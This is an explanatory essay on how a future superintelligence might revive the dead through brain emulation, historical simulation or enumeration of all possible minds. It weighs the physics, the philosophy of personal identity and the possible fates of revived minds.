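# What a future superintelligence might do with resurrected or simulated minds

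## How could a superintelligence bring back the dead?

Technological resurrection is the proposal that a future civilisation, or the machines that succeed it, could return the dead to life by physical means. In the version that physicists and philosophers have discussed most, a superintelligence would do this by running the dead as simulated minds on its hardware, in surroundings that it also simulates. A superintelligence is a mind, presumably artificial, that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Resurrection here means creating, after a person's death, a mind that continues that person's memories and character. Whether that mind would be the same person is a separate and much older dispute.

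The proposal assumes that a mind is what a brain computes, so a machine running the same computation would think and feel as the brain did. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, adopt this premise but concede that it is unsettled. If personal identity depends on unbroken consciousness, or on delicate quantum effects in living tissue, they expect revival to be only partial.

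The idea of using science to raise the dead is older than the computer. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that the living have a duty to resurrect all their ancestors through science, and he imagined people collecting the scattered atoms of the dead. In the 1960s the American Robert Ettinger proposed cryonics, the storage of bodies at very low temperatures until medicine can repair them. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that superintelligent archaeologists could infer long-dead people in fine detail from the traces they had left, and then run them in enormous simulators. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, described a final state of a collapsing universe in which life has unlimited computing power and could recreate everybody. He called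 this state the Omega Point, a name he borrowed from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about ancestor simulations, which are simulations of past human history detailed enough to contain conscious people. If advanced civilisations run many of these, simulated people will far outnumber the originals. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must hold: almost no civilisation becomes that advanced, almost none that does wants to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom was not writing about resurrection, but Alexey Turchin, who writes on life extension and the risks of advanced AI, proposes in *You Only Live Twice* running an ancestor simulation to bring back the dead. Turchin credits the idea in outline to a 2012 post by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong.

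### Running a preserved brain

The most conservative route requires the brain itself. Soon after death, a technician pumps a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to lock the tissue in place, then stores the brain. Later, a machine cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photographs each one under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the images and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. It doesn't show how strongly or how fast each cell responds, so modellers must fit those values to recordings from living brains or infer them from molecular labels in the tissue before they can start the model and connect it to a simulated body.

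*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a brain model an emulation if it matches the brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. It uses "simulation" in a narrower sense, for a model that matches only the outputs. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preservation and revival, describes a disagreement about what an emulation must reproduce. Some think it is enough to capture what each component computes, while others would also require the physical interactions of a biological brain, which might need special hardware.

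Researchers are a long way from mapping the connections in a whole human brain. They have about ten complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and several of the fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The images would take up between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) before compression.

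Mapping a brain may be easier than recording its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The best efforts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm, at speeds too slow to detect individual spikes. They expect physical constraints to prevent such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn how function follows from structure in small animals, then apply the rule to large brains that can only be mapped after death.

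Researchers have built working models of simple animals' nervous systems. Worm models with simulated bodies reproduce particular behaviours, and whole-brain fly models predict neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends the fly work to wiring that includes the nerve cord. Size is also less of an obstacle than it was. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain contains. But simulating a particular person's brain would also require that person's wiring.

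Some evidence on whether a dead brain's structure holds a person's memories comes from surgery. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient until electrical activity in the brain stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that patients come through without major loss of long-term memory or personality. Those memories must therefore be stored in something that persists without continuous activity, though neuroscientists disagree about what it is.

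For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024. Of these, 33 were specialists in memory traces and 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference; 230 finished the questionnaire. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory rests primarily on the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Participants then considered a brain fixed with aldehyde and deep-cooled under ideal conditions. Their median estimate of the probability that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median probability that a working emulation could be built from such a brain was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded from the same brain in life. The median respondent expected the first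 emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

These figures deserve some caution because only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the others replied, and one of the three researchers works at the European Biostasis Foundation. However, the invitation concealed the exact topic, which limits the risk that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Other forecasters are far bolder. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which calls for a coordinated research programme, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon, although this would be a lesser achievement than copying a particular person with their memories intact.

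Preservation is further along than emulation. According to Infobae's *Un procedimiento experimental logra conservar la estructura cerebral* (2026), the American company Nectome perfused pig brains with fixative immediately after clinical death and found the cells and their synaptic connections well preserved. Nobody has read a memory out of such a brain. The closest thing to a behavioural test is an experiment in which worms kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cites it as a proof of principle but acknowledges that no independent group has repeated it.

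### Reconstruction from traces

Almost everyone who has ever lived left no brain to scan. For them, Turchin proposes that a superintelligence simulate history. It first collects evidence about the past: archives, photographs, video, the memories of survivors, and DNA, which future archaeologists might extract from graves, old furniture, paper or even soil. It then starts a simulation of human history from known initial conditions, perhaps at the invention of writing or only around 1900, when records become more plentiful. Because the simulation would otherwise diverge from actual history, the superintelligence corrects it to match established facts, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. It may also compute backwards, from known outcomes to their causes. Whenever a simulated person dies, the superintelligence records the state of that mind. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and computes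 only their results. By the end of the simulation, it has approximate models of most people as they were at death.

Turchin argues that simulating everybody is more efficient than simulating one person, since one life cannot be simulated without parts of hundreds or thousands of others, and a run made for a single person would discard those parts. Simulating people in a shared world also lets the superintelligence apply the same evidence to many of them. For example, it can use a record that a town had a tower to infer something about the mind of every inhabitant, since they all knew the tower, and about whoever built it.

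A superintelligence could have more than enough computing power to simulate the dead. Bostrom estimated that simulating all the brain activity in human history would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 every second. Even at the higher estimate, it could repeat the whole simulation a million times a second, which would leave plenty of computing power for correcting errors.

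Information is the scarcer resource. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far less information than one would need to specify the brain that wrote it. A diary of a million words holds roughly 5 × 10^7 bits, while Tipler puts human memory at 10^15 bits, twenty million times as many.

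A simulation of all history would draw on more evidence than a model built from a diary, and it would generate a childhood where the diary model can only make up an anecdote. That childhood would fit the evidence but might not be the one the person lived. Checking the simulation against known facts can't correct details that nobody recorded, and Turchin concedes that uncertainty grows exponentially with distance in time. He thinks, for example, that we will never know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to murder his father. For someone who left almost no trace, the superintelligence would have to fill in nearly everything at random.

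### Trying every possible mind

Enumeration requires no records. If a superintelligence runs every possible human mind, each dead person will be among them, even though it cannot tell which ones they are. Tipler calls this brute force and proposes it as the fallback if reconstruction fails.

His figures make the size of the task easy to work out. A human brain stores about 10^15 bits. Each bit has two possible values, so the number of distinct memories a brain could hold is 2 multiplied by itself 10^15 times. To convert that to ordinary decimal notation, multiply the exponent by the logarithm of 2, which is about 0.301:

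2^(10^15) ≈ 10^(3 × 10^14)

This number has about 300 trillion digits. Writing it out at one digit a second would take about nine and a half million years. Tipler also allows for about 10^(10^6) possible human genomes, any of which could go with any memory, but that adds only about a million digits.

By contrast, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. He reasoned from a quantum limit on how fast a system with a given energy can change its state. His figure is close to the square of the universe's age measured in Planck times. The Planck time, the smallest unit of time with a clear meaning in present physics, is about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The ratio is 8 × 10^60, and its square is roughly 6 × 10^121, within two powers of ten of Lloyd's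 figure.

Suppose, absurdly, that a computer made of the entire observable universe could create and run a whole human mind in a single operation. After 13.8 billion years it would have produced 10^120 minds, enough to cover every possible memory of about 400 bits, or fifty typed characters.

Turchin argues that many minds on the list differ only trivially, so the number of significantly different people is much smaller. But even if only one in a trillion of those 10^15 bits mattered, a thousand bits would remain. That allows 2^1000, or about 10^301, different minds, which is still far beyond Lloyd's bound. If 10^15 bits is an underestimate, the problem is worse, because doubling the number of bits squares the number of minds.

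In 2006, Paul Almond suggested a way to create every possible mind by spreading the work over parallel worlds. A program fills a blank mind file with random ones and zeros taken from quantum events. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, then every possible mind appears somewhere, though each branch creates only one file. But a given person appears in a vanishingly small share of the branches, and Turchin points out that most of the files would contain gibberish or a damaged mind. Creating every possible mind within a single universe requires computing power that grows without limit, and the universe would have to be able to supply it.

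### A universe that has to collapse

Tipler postulates that life can continue for ever and asks what the cosmos must be like if that is true. He defines life as information processing. He takes "for ever" to mean that the total number of bits processed is infinite and that storage grows without bound, since a finite memory running endlessly would only repeat itself.

An ever-expanding universe fails this test because life would have to work across larger and larger volumes while the expansion stretched and weakened every signal. Eventually, communicating across the living region would take too much energy. Storage alone would not be the problem, since each bit takes less energy to store as space cools, and a finite supply of energy could in principle be enough for infinitely many bits.

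In a universe that stops expanding and collapses, the temperature climbs towards infinity, so processing each bit takes more and more energy. But most such universes contract at different rates in different directions, which makes the radiation hotter in some directions than in others. That difference supplies enough usable energy for an infinite amount of processing in the finite time before the end. Every region must also stay in contact with every other, so the universe must end in a single point, and life must have spread through all of it by then. Collapse would also help with reconstructing the dead, since light that left the earth long ago would eventually converge and pass within reach of the minds at the end. Tipler admits that he ignored how much of that light would be absorbed or scrambled on the way.

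A discovery in 1998, nine years after the article, seriously weakened its premise. Astronomers had expected gravity to be slowing the universe's expansion, but two teams studying distant exploding stars found it speeding up, as El Cronista's *¿El universo al borde del colapso?* recounts. Cosmologists named the unknown cause dark energy. If its strength never changes, as the standard model assumes, the universe will expand for ever and the Omega Point will never come.

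Recent work has made such a collapse more plausible. In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey telescope in Arizona that maps galaxies in three dimensions, combined its map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with other measurements and found signs that dark energy may be weakening. Weakening alone would not cause a collapse. Science Times' *Weakening Dark Energy and DESI Galaxy Maps* (2026) explains that dark energy might fade towards zero and leave the universe coasting outwards, or might change sign and pull everything together. Henry Tye of Cornell University, with Hoang Luu and Yu-Cheng Qiu, modelled the second possibility. The News International's *New study suggests universe can end in ‘Big Crunch’ in 20bn years* reports that, in their model, the universe expands for about 11 billion more years, then contracts and ends about 20 billion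 years from now. The three stress how uncertain the prediction is.

The evidence since then has been mixed. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that astronomers were relieved to find the acceleration intact. Another 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). In November, Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quoted the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, Catherine Heymans, as very convinced that the expansion may differ from what theory predicts, but called a final collapse only a remote possibility. Tipler's first condition, that the universe eventually collapses, is therefore a slight possibility again, as one outcome of one family of models. The recent work doesn't support his other conditions,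 which include life spreading throughout the universe and no regions being cut off from one another. Without these, the universe would collapse without the dead being brought back.

Tipler still defends the Omega Point. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), he says he had always expected a period of acceleration but placed it in the contracting phase, which he calls the worst mistake of his life. He now claims to derive the Omega Point from known physics. He argues that if a black hole evaporated completely, it would violate unitarity, the rule that quantum processes never destroy information. He concludes that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating.

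The argument's weak point is the claim that a black hole destroys information when it evaporates completely. Stephen Hawking, who first made this claim, abandoned it in 2004, and most specialists now expect the information to survive. Without the claim, a universe can expand forever without breaking any physical law. But this doubt affects only enumeration and the recovery of old light. Scanning a preserved brain and rerunning recorded history take a finite amount of computing and could work in a universe that never collapses.

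### The position of the revived

By any of these routes, the people brought back would exist only as long as someone else's machine ran them. Tipler writes that the Omega Point could replay a revived person's old life unchanged, let the person go on to think and feel new things, or provide an undying body or a world made to order. He expects kindness, partly because he thinks it would take few resources, but he writes that what happens to the dead is "entirely up to the Omega Point". In his account, they would have nothing to offer in return and no way to enforce a claim, and if they found themselves in heaven rather than hell, they would owe it to what theologians call grace.

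## Would the mind brought back be the person who died?

A woman who hopes to wake up in Tipler's heaven assumes that the simulated mind would be conscious, that it would be her, and that she should care what happens to it because it would be her. She could be right about only some of this. A simulation might behave exactly like her without being conscious. It might be conscious but be a new person who wrongly believes she has lived before. And some philosophers think that the dead woman could have everything worth wanting from survival even if the simulation were a new person. These questions are easiest to separate when the superintelligence makes only one successor for each dead person.

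### Whether a simulation could be conscious

Tipler defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, which means that judges cannot tell its conversation from a human's. He imagines a city simulated down to the last atom, whose inhabitants think, talk and bump into things just as the real inhabitants do. Nothing they could try would reveal that they are inside a computer. As far as they can tell they exist, and Tipler concludes that they do. He also treats a perfect simulation as identical to the thing it simulates, on the principle that two things are identical if nobody could ever tell them apart.

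In Internet Infidels' *Tipler*, a review of Tipler's later book *The Physics of Immortality*, the philosopher Graham Oppy objects that this confuses a thing with a representation of it. A computer model of a man represents flesh and blood but contains none. Oppy argues that the computer likewise contains representations of conscious states, which people outside could interpret, but nobody inside it has those states. The phrase "as far as they can tell" therefore assumes what Tipler needs to prove, since only a conscious being can tell anything. If Oppy is right, a superintelligence could run simulated heavens and hells forever and nobody in them would enjoy or suffer anything.

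Functionalists reply that it depends on what the computer is simulating. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds, because adding only requires producing the right number from the numbers put in. Functionalists think mental states are like adding. On their view, pain is whatever state injury normally causes and that in turn causes distress, avoidance and a wish for it to stop, so a program with a state that plays this role would actually be in pain.

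Oppy allows that a person might come back as a robot, which helps functionalists. His doubts are about whether the robot would be the same person. But the robot's brain could be the same computer he has just ruled out, with cameras and limbs attached. If the robot is conscious, it is hard to see why it would stop being so when someone unplugged the cameras and fed it the same signals from a simulated street. Oppy could answer that the robot would feel nothing either, but then he would be objecting to functionalism in general.

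The best-known case against functionalism is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, which is in effect a computer program. His answers would satisfy a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Tipler replies that no human being could run such a program by hand, any more than they could jump to the Moon. Oppy points out that this doesn't matter, because functionalism is a claim about what a mind is, and even a merely possible counterexample would refute it. Tipler also suggests giving the computer sensors to connect its symbols with the world, but Mutschler (1995), in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, notes that Searle had already answered this.

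Tipler has a better reply to Ned Block's variant, in which the whole population of China acts as the neurons of one brain. He says that a nation could understand what none of its members understands, just as a brain thinks although no neuron does. Oppy considers this beside the point, since the intuition is that people signalling to one another this way would never add up to a mind. But the brain's 86 billion cells signalling to one another do add up to a mind, even though they don't sound like one either.

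David Chalmers has given functionalists a stronger argument. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness needed living tissue, it would have to vanish when one particular chip was installed, or fade while the patient went on sincerely reporting bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the patient would still be conscious at the end.

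Chalmers's argument is not a proof, and it applies only to a machine that reproduces the brain's internal workings. A program that worked quite differently inside could pass Tipler's test by imitating a dead man's conversation, and the argument would give no reason to think that it felt anything. The case for consciousness is therefore stronger for an emulation of a scanned brain than for a convincing imitation built from someone's letters.

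### Flew's replica

If the simulation is conscious, it could still be a different person from the one who died. The British philosopher Antony Flew argued that no replica, however perfect, could be the same person as its original. He said that rewarding or punishing a replica of him on Judgement Day for what the original Flew had done would be as unfair as rewarding or punishing one identical twin for what the other did. This argument became known as the Replica Objection.

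Tipler argues in a long note that two beings with the same genes and the same mind program are one person, and that the law should hold them equally responsible. Twins are different people, he says, because their memories differ. He claims the law already treats copies of computer programs as the same, since someone who used a word processor without paying for it could not escape liability by telling the court that his copy was only a replica. He adds that any scientist would regard two physically indistinguishable systems as the same.

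The word "same" has two meanings here, which Derek Parfit illustrates with billiard balls in *The Unimportance of Identity*. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was, but it is numerically identical because it is still that ball. Oppy argues that Flew was talking about numerical identity and that Tipler replied with a point about likeness.

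Oppy makes a similar reply to the legal analogy. The owner of a copyright owns a type of program, and every copy is an instance of that type. But people act as individual instances, so if an exact duplicate of Oppy committed a murder on Earth while Oppy was on the Moon, Oppy would not be guilty of it. He also imagines a perfect replica of Tipler, produced by a freak of nature, walking out of a Louisiana bayou. He suspects that even Tipler would deny that the replica had any claim to Tipler's family and fortune.

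These examples show that exact likeness is not enough for identity. But in each of them the original is still alive, whereas in a resurrection the original is dead. Tipler could narrow his claim and say that likeness is enough when there is only one candidate. Bernard Williams argued against this by imagining a man with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and then a second man just like him. They could not both be Fawkes, because they are two different people. But the evidence for each is as good as it was for the first man alone, so Williams concluded that a single such man wouldn't be Fawkes either, and that a person must keep the same body to remain the same person.

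### Bodies, memories and causes

If Williams is right, no simulation is the person who died. Defenders of a bodily account disagree about how much of the body has to last, and some require only enough of the brain to support a living person. But even the least destructive route to a simulated mind cuts the brain into slices and runs the mind on different hardware, so it fails this weaker requirement too.

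John Locke thought that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, he could therefore expect to be present at the resurrection in a very different body. He also accepted that if his little finger were cut off and his consciousness went with it, he would go with the finger.

Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) gives a more exact version. It starts from direct psychological links, such as those between an experience and a memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of a lasting trait. Two people at different times are psychologically connected to the extent that these links hold between them, and psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of these links join them. An old man may remember nothing of being five, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered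 being twenty, and so on back. Parfit suggests that continuity is sufficient for identity if it doesn't branch, meaning that nobody else alive at the time is continuous with the same person. He can therefore say that the single man is Guy Fawkes, if the continuity is genuine.

For the continuity to be genuine, the man's memories must come from Fawkes's life. A patient who believes he is Napoleon may seem to remember Austerlitz and might even get the details right. Parfit therefore borrows from Sydney Shoemaker the concept of quasi-memory, or q-memory. Someone q-remembers an experience if he has a belief about it that seems like a memory, somebody really had the experience, and the belief depends on that experience in the way ordinary memories do. The definition does not require the person who q-remembers an experience to be the person who had it, so Parfit can use q-memory to explain identity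 without circular reasoning.

Ordinarily, experiences cause later memories through a living brain. Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* opens with a story about whether another kind of cause would be enough. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys it, and a machine on Mars builds an exact copy from new matter. People who accept a psychological account of identity may require the normal cause, in which case they would say the traveller has died. If they accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, they would say he has arrived on Mars.

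A mind run from a preserved brain is in much the same position as the traveller, after a longer delay and without a biological body. The experience changed the synapse, the microscope photographed the synapse, and the simulation copies the photograph. Reconstruction is harder to classify. If a superintelligence used a woman's letter about her wedding to give a simulated woman a memory of it, the memory would depend on the wedding in roughly the way the first woman's knowledge would if she had amnesia and read the letter herself. We wouldn't normally say that she remembered the day. Anything the letter left out, such as the smell of the church, would come from the superintelligence.

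Enumeration would not bring the dead woman back on any of these accounts. If a superintelligence runs all possible minds, one of them may match her perfectly, but only by coincidence, because nothing in her life caused the match. Oppy makes this point about future robots built without information from the original. Even someone who accepts any kind of cause still requires one, and so would also deny that she had come back.

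Oppy also doubts that a complete list of brain states would be a complete list of people. A person's thoughts may depend partly on their surroundings and history. A memory of Vienna is about Vienna partly because the person has been there or heard of it, and a mind assembled from random bits has no such connection to the city.

Tipler says people revived by brute force would probably not care whether they belonged to our history or another possible one, as long as they were alive. He may be right, but that would not help someone living now who wants to know whether one of them will be her. He concedes that if it matters which history the revived belong to, some information from the past is needed.

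### Parfit's argument that identity doesn't matter

In his 1971 article, Parfit uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins to argue that a person who wants to survive need not want to be identical with anyone in the future.

Parfit assumes that a man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into another body. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he should also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other. Now suppose they put the two halves into separate bodies, and both patients wake up with his character and memories. He can't be both patients, because they are two people who could live apart. Since the halves were exactly similar, nothing makes him one rather than the other. The remaining possibility is that he is neither, which sounds like death. But his relation to each patient is the same as if the other half had been lost, and then he would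 have survived. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. Regarding the operation as death would be like refusing a drug that doubled your remaining years because you thought twice as many was the same as none.

Parfit concludes that the man loses his identity but nothing that matters. His relation to each patient is what matters, and in ordinary life this relation accompanies identity because people don't divide. A single successor might therefore also have everything that matters without being the same person.

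*On "The Importance of Self-Identity"* (Parfit, 1971) applies this directly to resurrection. In its example, God makes a completely accurate replica of Parfit after his death. The replica is not clearly Parfit, and their psychological continuity has an unusual cause, the mind of God instead of a brain. Parfit thinks it wholly reasonable to regard this as being as good or as bad as survival, because the continuity needs only a reliable cause.

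Parfit compares two people who take no comfort from it. One minds the unusual cause. Parfit finds this surprising but allows that it may involve no false belief. The other doesn't mind the cause but is upset that the replica won't unambiguously be him. Parfit thinks this man is mistaken, and compares him to a patient with artificial lungs who doesn't miss his old lungs but worries that he isn't unambiguously breathing.

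In Wiggins's case, each patient wakes up with half of the original brain. The case shows that identity can be lost while what matters is kept, but it doesn't show this about the brain. Someone may accept the whole argument and still think that what matters is the survival of enough brain tissue to carry on one's mental life, and a simulation has none. Parfit later dropped any restriction on the cause, and *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) describes his mature view as one on which psychological connectedness and continuity matter, whatever their cause. But Wiggins's case doesn't give people who care about their brains a reason to accept that view.

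### A reconstruction that is 90% right

Tipler's reply to Flew covers only indistinguishable copies, and a mind rebuilt from letters and photographs would not be one. In his later book, Tipler says that two people are the same if they share an "essential personality", but Oppy doubts that this phrase has a precise meaning. Parfit's view is better suited to imperfect copies because it treats survival as a matter of degree.

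Suppose a superintelligence reconstructs a dead man and gets 90% of his memories right. Parfit imagines a series of operations, each of which replaces more of someone's cells than the last and produces a person less like him. The series runs from replacing nothing to destroying him and building a replica of Greta Garbo, who is clearly somebody else. If the patient must always be either himself or another person, then at some point in the series, replacing a few more cells must end his life. Parfit finds that hard to believe. He thinks that in the middle of the series the question "Is it still him?" is empty, because we could know everything that had happened and would only have to choose how to describe it. Whether the reconstructed man is the one who died could be an empty question too.

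We can still ask how strongly the two men are connected, but the share of memories that are accurate may overstate the connection. Suppose the records supplied 60% of the recreated man's memories, and the superintelligence made up the other 40% and guessed three quarters of them correctly. Then 90% of his memories are accurate, but only the 60% from the records depend on anything that happened to the dead man, because the other 30% are lucky guesses.

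The remaining 10%, which are false, are worse than gaps. Everyone forgets far more than a tenth of their life and nobody thinks this kills them, but most people don't also remember a brother who never existed. The harm also depends on which memories are false. False memories of a thousand breakfasts would hardly matter, but a false memory of betraying a friend might change the man's character. He couldn't correct it because it would feel like any other memory, and the superintelligence would have no record to check it against. Most of the dead left few records or none, so their proportion of real memories would be far below 60%.

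The idea that survival comes in degrees is harder to accept when the future contains pain. If someone is going to torture the reconstructed man, it seems that the dead man will either feel it or not, and that he can't feel 60% of it. In a 1970 paper, Williams imagined being told that he would be tortured tomorrow. He thought it would hardly calm him to hear that he would first lose his memories and receive someone else's.

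Parfit argues that there could be a yes-or-no fact about whether the man brought back is the man who died if each of us were something like a soul, which is either wholly present or wholly absent. He accepts that this might have been true, but sees no good evidence for it. Without souls, "yes" and "no" describe the same course of events, in which a man with these memories, produced in this way, is in pain. This removes the mystery but leaves open how much the man who died should have feared the torture. If his concern should depend on how strongly he is connected to the man brought back, he had some reason to fear it, though less than if it had been due the following week.

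The connection would keep weakening after the man was revived. Tipler estimates that a human brain can store about a thousand years of experience, so in a longer life the man would have to forget or be given more memory. Parfit describes imaginary beings whose bodies last forever while their memories, plans and characters slowly change. He thinks it more accurate to call such a life a series of selves than a single immortal person. Later selves would eventually be as distant from the first as Parfit is from his great-great-grandson. On this view, a person's selfish reasons to fear a century in hell, or to look forward to one in heaven, are weaker the later that century comes.

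But the suffering in those later centuries would be just as bad, because if the revived mind is conscious, its pain matters morally whether it is the dead person, a partial survivor or a stranger. A woman who accepts a bodily account of identity can stop fearing that she will wake up in a simulated hell, but someone else would wake up there, remembering the woman's life and believing it was her own. If the superintelligence meant the hell as a punishment, it would be worse if Flew is right, because the person punished would have done nothing wrong. Identity, or whatever Parfit would put in its place, determines whether people alive now should hope or fear for their own sake. Of the objections to Tipler, only Oppy's, that there is nobody inside the computer, would make a simulated hell harmless.

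## What could be done with minds that are brought back?

Whoever runs a simulated mind decides what body it has, what world it lives in, how long it lasts and what it learns. Tipler and Turchin mostly describe pleasant uses of this power, but a superintelligence could also keep the revived as research subjects, lose track of them, or delete them after a few hours. Four questions help to compare these fates. How good is the life for the person living it? How long does it last? Can the person leave, for another world or by ceasing to exist? And do they know that they died, that they are in a simulation and who is running it?

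| Fate | Welfare | Duration | Freedom to leave | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of the old life | As before | One lifetime, or the same one repeatedly | None | None |
| Further life in a familiar or ideal world | High | Open-ended | Possible | Possible |
| Guided improvement | Rising | Open-ended | Possible | Full |
| Merging into the larger mind | Unknown | Endless | Doubtful | Vast |
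| Purgatory of persuasion | Mixed | Until the person reforms | Only by reforming | Probably full |
| Afterlife built to religious expectation | High | Open-ended | Little at first | False at first, corrected later |
| Research or entertainment | Anything | Until the work ends or interest fades | None | Usually none |
| Neglect | Usually low | Until somebody notices | None | Little |
| Hell | Very low | Lasting | None | Either |
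| Deletion | None | Over | Does not arise | None |

The superintelligence could change many of these entries. For example, it could tell its research subjects everything, or refuse to let anyone leave an ideal world.

### The old life, repeated or continued

In 1976 the theologian John Hick attacked Wolfhart Pannenberg's view that the resurrected life is our present life as God sees it from eternity. Hick took this to mean a replay, and asked what use it would be to someone who had lived "a poor stunted life". A child who died of a fever at two would die of it again at the same age. Tipler thinks Hick misjudged Pannenberg, but accepts that the Omega Point could give the dead the pointless replay that Hick ridiculed. Nobody in an exact replay could know they were in one, because realising it would be a thought they never had the first time.

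Turchin's simulation of history would be close to a replay, and skipping the worst moments would make the recreated people less accurate copies. Turchin imagines someone who lies awake all night with toothache and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. If no record of the decision survives, the superintelligence can simulate the night to find out what he decided, or spare him the night and pick an answer at random. Turchin concludes that anyone who wants an exact copy of themselves must relive all the suffering of their life, and he doubts that everybody would agree to this, even if paradise followed.

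Tipler would prefer resurrected people to continue their lives from where they stopped. *The Physics of Immortality* (Tipler, 1994) describes this in much more detail than his earlier article. Each person could have a private copy of the visible universe, with ten billion Earths from different periods, and could visit other people in theirs. Tipler says there will be sex for those who want it, and that the Omega Point could search all possible people for each person's ideal partner.

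Tipler estimates how strongly meeting the most beautiful possible woman would affect a man. He uses the Weber–Fechner law, which says that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Tipler reasons that the most beautiful of the world's billion or so women would affect a man nine times as much as a woman in the top tenth, because the logarithm of a billion is nine times the logarithm of ten. The most beautiful of all genetically possible women would affect him about 100,000 times as much as the most beautiful living woman, which he says is more than a man's nervous system could stand. The law describes responses to things like brightness and weight, but Tipler applies it to how rare a person is, so the number means very little. His simpler point is that finite beings have finite desires, which a being with enough resources could satisfy.

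That is easier to accept for desires that involve only one person. Tipler says the Omega Point could make unrequited love, which about two thirds of adults experience, mutual. But if the woman a man loves has also been revived, the superintelligence would have to either change her feelings or create a version of her who loves him, and that version would be a different person.

Some improvements would have to come slowly. Tipler describes a man born blind whose eyes surgeons repaired when he was an adult. A week later he couldn't tell the shape of an orange until he had touched it, and he described a blue square and a triangle as blue and round. His whole personality had formed around hearing and touch. Tipler thinks that if the superintelligence revived such a man with working sight, it would be reviving a different person. Instead, it would have to repair his eyes and teach him to see. It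 could guide his character in the same way, by working out where each choice would lead and advising him before he made it.

Tipler calls the end of this process perfection but admits that the word could mean many things. The Omega Point would preserve the perfected person forever and might erase all record of the wrongs they had done, although their victims might object. It could also let people merge into its own mind. Tipler says he can't imagine what life as such a being would be like. Whether a person would survive merging depends on how much of them the larger mind kept.

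### Comfortable and deceived

Turchin points out that waking up in a strange future is not what most people hope for after death. He proposes putting each person in a simulated afterlife that at first looks like the one their religion promised. The superintelligence would then gradually teach them where they really were, which he compares to being back at school.

At the start, such a person would be happy but deceived. Suppose a widow wakes in the heaven she used to pray for and finds her husband there. If he had expected a different afterlife, or none, the superintelligence would have put him somewhere else, and the man she meets would be an imitation. The longer her education takes, the more her happiness will depend on him, and the more it will hurt to learn the truth. But telling her on the first day could also be cruel.

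Some believers die convinced that they are damned, and a superintelligence that followed the rule literally would send them to hell. Turchin offers the proposal as a kindness, so he would presumably make an exception, but then the superintelligence would be choosing which beliefs to honour.

A superintelligence might also revive a medieval nun to ask about her convent. It tells her the truth, makes her comfortable, listens to her for a month and then deletes her. She knows everything the widow doesn't, and for that month she may be just as well off. But she can't refuse and has no future, while the widow could live for centuries.

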